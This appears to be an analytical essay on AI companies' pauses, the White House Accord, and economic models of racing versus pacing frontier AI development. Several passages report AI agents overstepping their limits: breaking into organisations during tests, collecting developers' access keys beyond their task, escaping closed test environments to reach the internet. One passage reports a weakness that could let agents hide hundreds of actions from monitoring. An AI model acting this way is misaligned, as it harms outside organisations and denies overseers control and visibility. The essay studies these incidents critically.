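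Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations since April, during tests it had set up wrongly. Malicious code from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI later reviewed its agents' other activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That number doesn't measure the damage, since an unauthorised action can be anything from a stray query to a break-in. In one case, agents collecting data from US government websites went beyond their task and found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив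 их от интернета*.

The organisations in these cases are a third group that can lose when capability rises quickly. A restricted release may keep a model away from criminals, but it did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents were already running inside OpenAI. Delaying release helps if the company uses the time to seal the testing environment, but more testing in a badly sealed one gives the model more chances to get out.

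These incidents are clearer evidence that capable models are dangerous to test than that racing caused the danger, because a company without rivals can also set up a test wrongly.

### The companies' pauses

A pause is only good evidence that a company can resist pressure to race if the company could have gone ahead, and if it gave something up by pausing while its rivals carried on.

| Decision | What came before it | How it ended |
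|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its training (August) | The attack on Hugging Face | After two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic stops outside hacking tests and pauses riskier training (August) | The break-ins it disclosed in July | Training paused for several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training of its best models (20 September) | A model got limited access to the internet | After 11 days |
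| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results in internal safety tests | OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 26 November |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | No incident, according to the company | Due to end in January at the earliest |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI also moved resources into safety during the August pause. But on 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers and made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests, instead of withholding the model. Without an earlier launch date for comparison, outsiders can't tell whether the pause delayed the release.

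OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, less than a quarter of the seven weeks for which a leading model typically stayed in first place. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its closed test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source programs and mistakes in OpenAI's set-up, and some of these let them reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and restarted training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

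This work also helped outsiders. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. Its programmers had corrected the mistake in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they released a version with the fix only after OpenAI's report. However, the research groups METR and Redwood Research said in October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked this.

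The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of resistance, because OpenAI gave up a release it had planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorised. While OpenAI waited, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold its model back, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product, especially for a company that has just had to warn 100 organisations about its agents. OpenAI had released a successor by 26 November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*, so customers waited at most about two months longer for an upgrade.

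### The September essay and the White House Accord

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. By then 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over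 safety.

Praising an essay costs nothing. Admitting evaluators does cost something, because they may find embarrassing problems, but it doesn't slow anyone down.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee provide further oversight. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't mention how fast the companies develop their models. It therefore doesn't show that they are willing to slow down.

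### Anthropic's delay

In November METR estimated, from about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the finding may hold only for well-defined tasks that a computer can grade. Most of the year METR measured came before Amodei's essay, so the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic ignored his advice.

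On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, saying that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January and would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that no incident had caused the delay, and that six weeks was "substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

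If the account is accurate, this is the clearest case of a company resisting pressure to race. Anthropic acted when there was no emergency and while Google and OpenAI were releasing models. It also did more than it had promised, because its February policy does not commit it to delay in a close race.

But outsiders can't verify Anthropic's dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day training begins. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed in October for its public share sale. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties, the article accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something.

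It is also uncertain how much Anthropic gave up. It released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so it had something new to sell before its next model. Its shares rose almost 16% on the day of the essay, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway. Amodei has also said that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. That is hard to reconcile with Graham's statement in April that the company had never formally planned to make that version generally available.

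Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable successors. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. He fears that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, and he wants people to have time to study each model before it helps build the next. A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Neither proposal was law at the beginning of December.

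### Two firms and a safety threshold

Companies might keep to a slower pace without a law if each expected the others to do the same. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two firms that care only about profit would do so.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, the level that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than full speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a yearly hazard λ of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the full model the hazard can grow with the distance above the threshold, but a constant λ is enough to show the main result.

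At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both race, profits grow at α − β. If both stay exactly at the threshold, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no risk. Pacing therefore costs each firm (1 − *g*)(α − β) in growth and saves it λ. From a tie at the threshold, both do at least as well by pacing if

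λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Suppose equal progress at full speed raises profits by 4% a year, and safety advances at half of full speed. Pacing then lowers profit growth by two percentage points, so it is worthwhile once the hazard reaches 2% a year.

Firms may still race at that level. If both slow down, each loses the benefit of its own progress but suffers less from the other's. A leader that slows down alone loses that benefit and still suffers from its rival's progress. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium, in which neither firm gains by changing its plan alone, until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α. With α at 10% and β at 6%, the hazard would have to exceed 5% a year.

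This table applies the formulas to those invented numbers. Values are in years of today's profit, and firms discount future profits by 8% a year.

| Yearly hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 16.7 | Racing |
| 3% | 14.3 | 16.7 | Either |
| 6% | 10 | 16.7 | Pacing |

At 3%, both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. This resembles the version of the game between companies A and B in which a credible assurance solves the problem.

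Pacing also becomes harder the later it starts. Firms already above the threshold have to pause until safety catches up, and their existing models remain dangerous in the meantime. In the 3% example, two tied firms would accept a pause of up to about 3.4 years. If safety took longer to catch up, they would do better to keep racing.

Hidden progress makes cheating more attractive. Rivals can see the models a company has released but not the ones it is still developing. If new models stay secret for some months, a firm can race for that long before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it has gained. The effect of this delay depends on the hazard. With the numbers above and a hazard of 3%, pacing can continue even if detection takes up to about six years. At 2.1%, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, a delay of seven months is enough to end it.

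Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for evaluators inside companies, who could tell rivals about progress before a launch. Armstrong and colleagues had found that knowing more about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to what they learn. Companies may not want to reveal much. Anthropic removed many details from METR's report on Anthropic's speed. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An evaluator could avoid some of this risk by publishing how fast a company is moving without revealing its methods.

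In the model, both firms know the hazard and agree about it, but real companies don't. If one believes the hazard is 1% and the other 3%, the first will race and the second may have little reason to hold back. The argument also depends on the disaster ruining the firms themselves, so it applies better to losing control of AI than to most hacking, which mainly harms outsiders.

### Three labs and a common rule

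Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much difference a binding rule would make. His model covers what he calls the takeoff period, from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs decides what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs decide, and that safety research continues during a slowdown, so delaying more capable models makes them less dangerous.

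| Who sets the pace | Share of computing spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule without a deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

After 69 months of doubling, a share of 0.06% is more computing power than a lab had in total at the start, even though such a small share looks like a complete stop.

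Racing labs go faster for two reasons. Each lab bears only a third of the danger it adds and ignores the share that falls on the other labs. Each also wants a commercial prize, which it is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. In the model, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

Gan expresses the result as a hurdle, the reduction in total hazard that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. For *N* labs it is

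*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. A common rule doesn't change who wins and counts all the danger, so its hurdle is only 0.25%.

Restraint by one lab lowers the chance of catastrophe only about a quarter as much as the common rule does. If one lab cuts its share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. The rivals slow down a little because one competitor has almost left the race, but each still wants to beat the other.

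The White House Accord does not change the hurdle. In the model, if the Accord's audits led every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The labs would use some of the extra safety to go faster, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule with the same share of computing power devoted to safety, the chance would be 4%. The model shows only that the audits leave the reward for speed in place, and can't be used to predict how well they would work.

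Most of these numbers are based on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and sets κ so that labs in the model choose that share. The model therefore shows what a common rule would change if real labs raced this hard, but it can't be evidence that they do.

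When he lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the labs choose the assumed speed. He cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but those estimates do not assume that AI develops at full speed.

The finding about one lab's restraint also assumes that each lab chooses one share for the whole period and can't reward a rival for waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down can bring its rival to the same pace if the rival plans to cooperate once it catches up. Anthropic's delay could start such a process, but Google's and OpenAI's launches in November show no sign of it so far.

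Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published every discovery at once, because none could then get ahead. Gan notes that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish. In hacking, publishing everything would also end the defenders' head start.

### Whether restraint helps a rival

Amodei opposes stopping altogether. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The 90-day wait he wants from Congress would apply only to using a new model for research on its successors, so it would delay progress by less than 90 days.

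Slowing down could also weaken defenders. If open-weight models are four months behind and the leading labs pause for six weeks while the followers continue, the gap shrinks to about two and a half months. But defenders would keep the models they already have and could use the pause to install fixes. Followers that rely on distillation would slow down too.

Another objection is that safety rules may protect the companies already in front. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, replied to Amodei that companies with armies of lawyers would write the rules and shut others out, Freedom Bunker reported. He also complained that Amodei had not explained who would control the regulator. The objection is strongest against expensive tests and licences that a new competitor would need. It is weaker against a waiting period that applies only to the leading companies, though they might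 still welcome a rule that stops them from overtaking one another.

Supporters of racing also argue that safety research needs the most advanced models, both to study and to help with the work. If so, a pause would slow safety research as well as capability. Fudenberg and Koh assume the opposite, because their threshold keeps rising even when both firms stop. The case for pacing therefore depends in good part on how much safety research can achieve with existing models.

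In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that the first country with AGI could dominate all the others. They still reject racing, partly because it makes the opponent more likely to race too. Their version of the prisoner's dilemma gives a country 4 points for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only the opponent does.

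If the opponent is 90% likely to race when the country races, but only 20% likely when it holds back, racing is worth 2.2 points on average and restraint 2.4. If restraint lowered the opponent's chance of racing only to 30%, restraint would be worth 2.1 and racing would be better again. The points are arbitrary, but the calculation shows how much restraint has to change the opponent's behaviour to be the better choice.

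Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers of a race between the United States and China: the other side may win, fear of losing may start a war, and both may lose control of the AI. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American talk of winning could push it to do so. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a similar complaint about companies. He thinks Anthropic's "race to the top" on safety also encourages its rivals to go faster.

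China's intentions are hard to check. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way analysts could count Soviet missile launchers from satellite images in 1961, and that tests often misjudge those capabilities. A government that wanted proof of a rival's restraint before slowing down would probably need evaluators in the rival's labs as well as its own.
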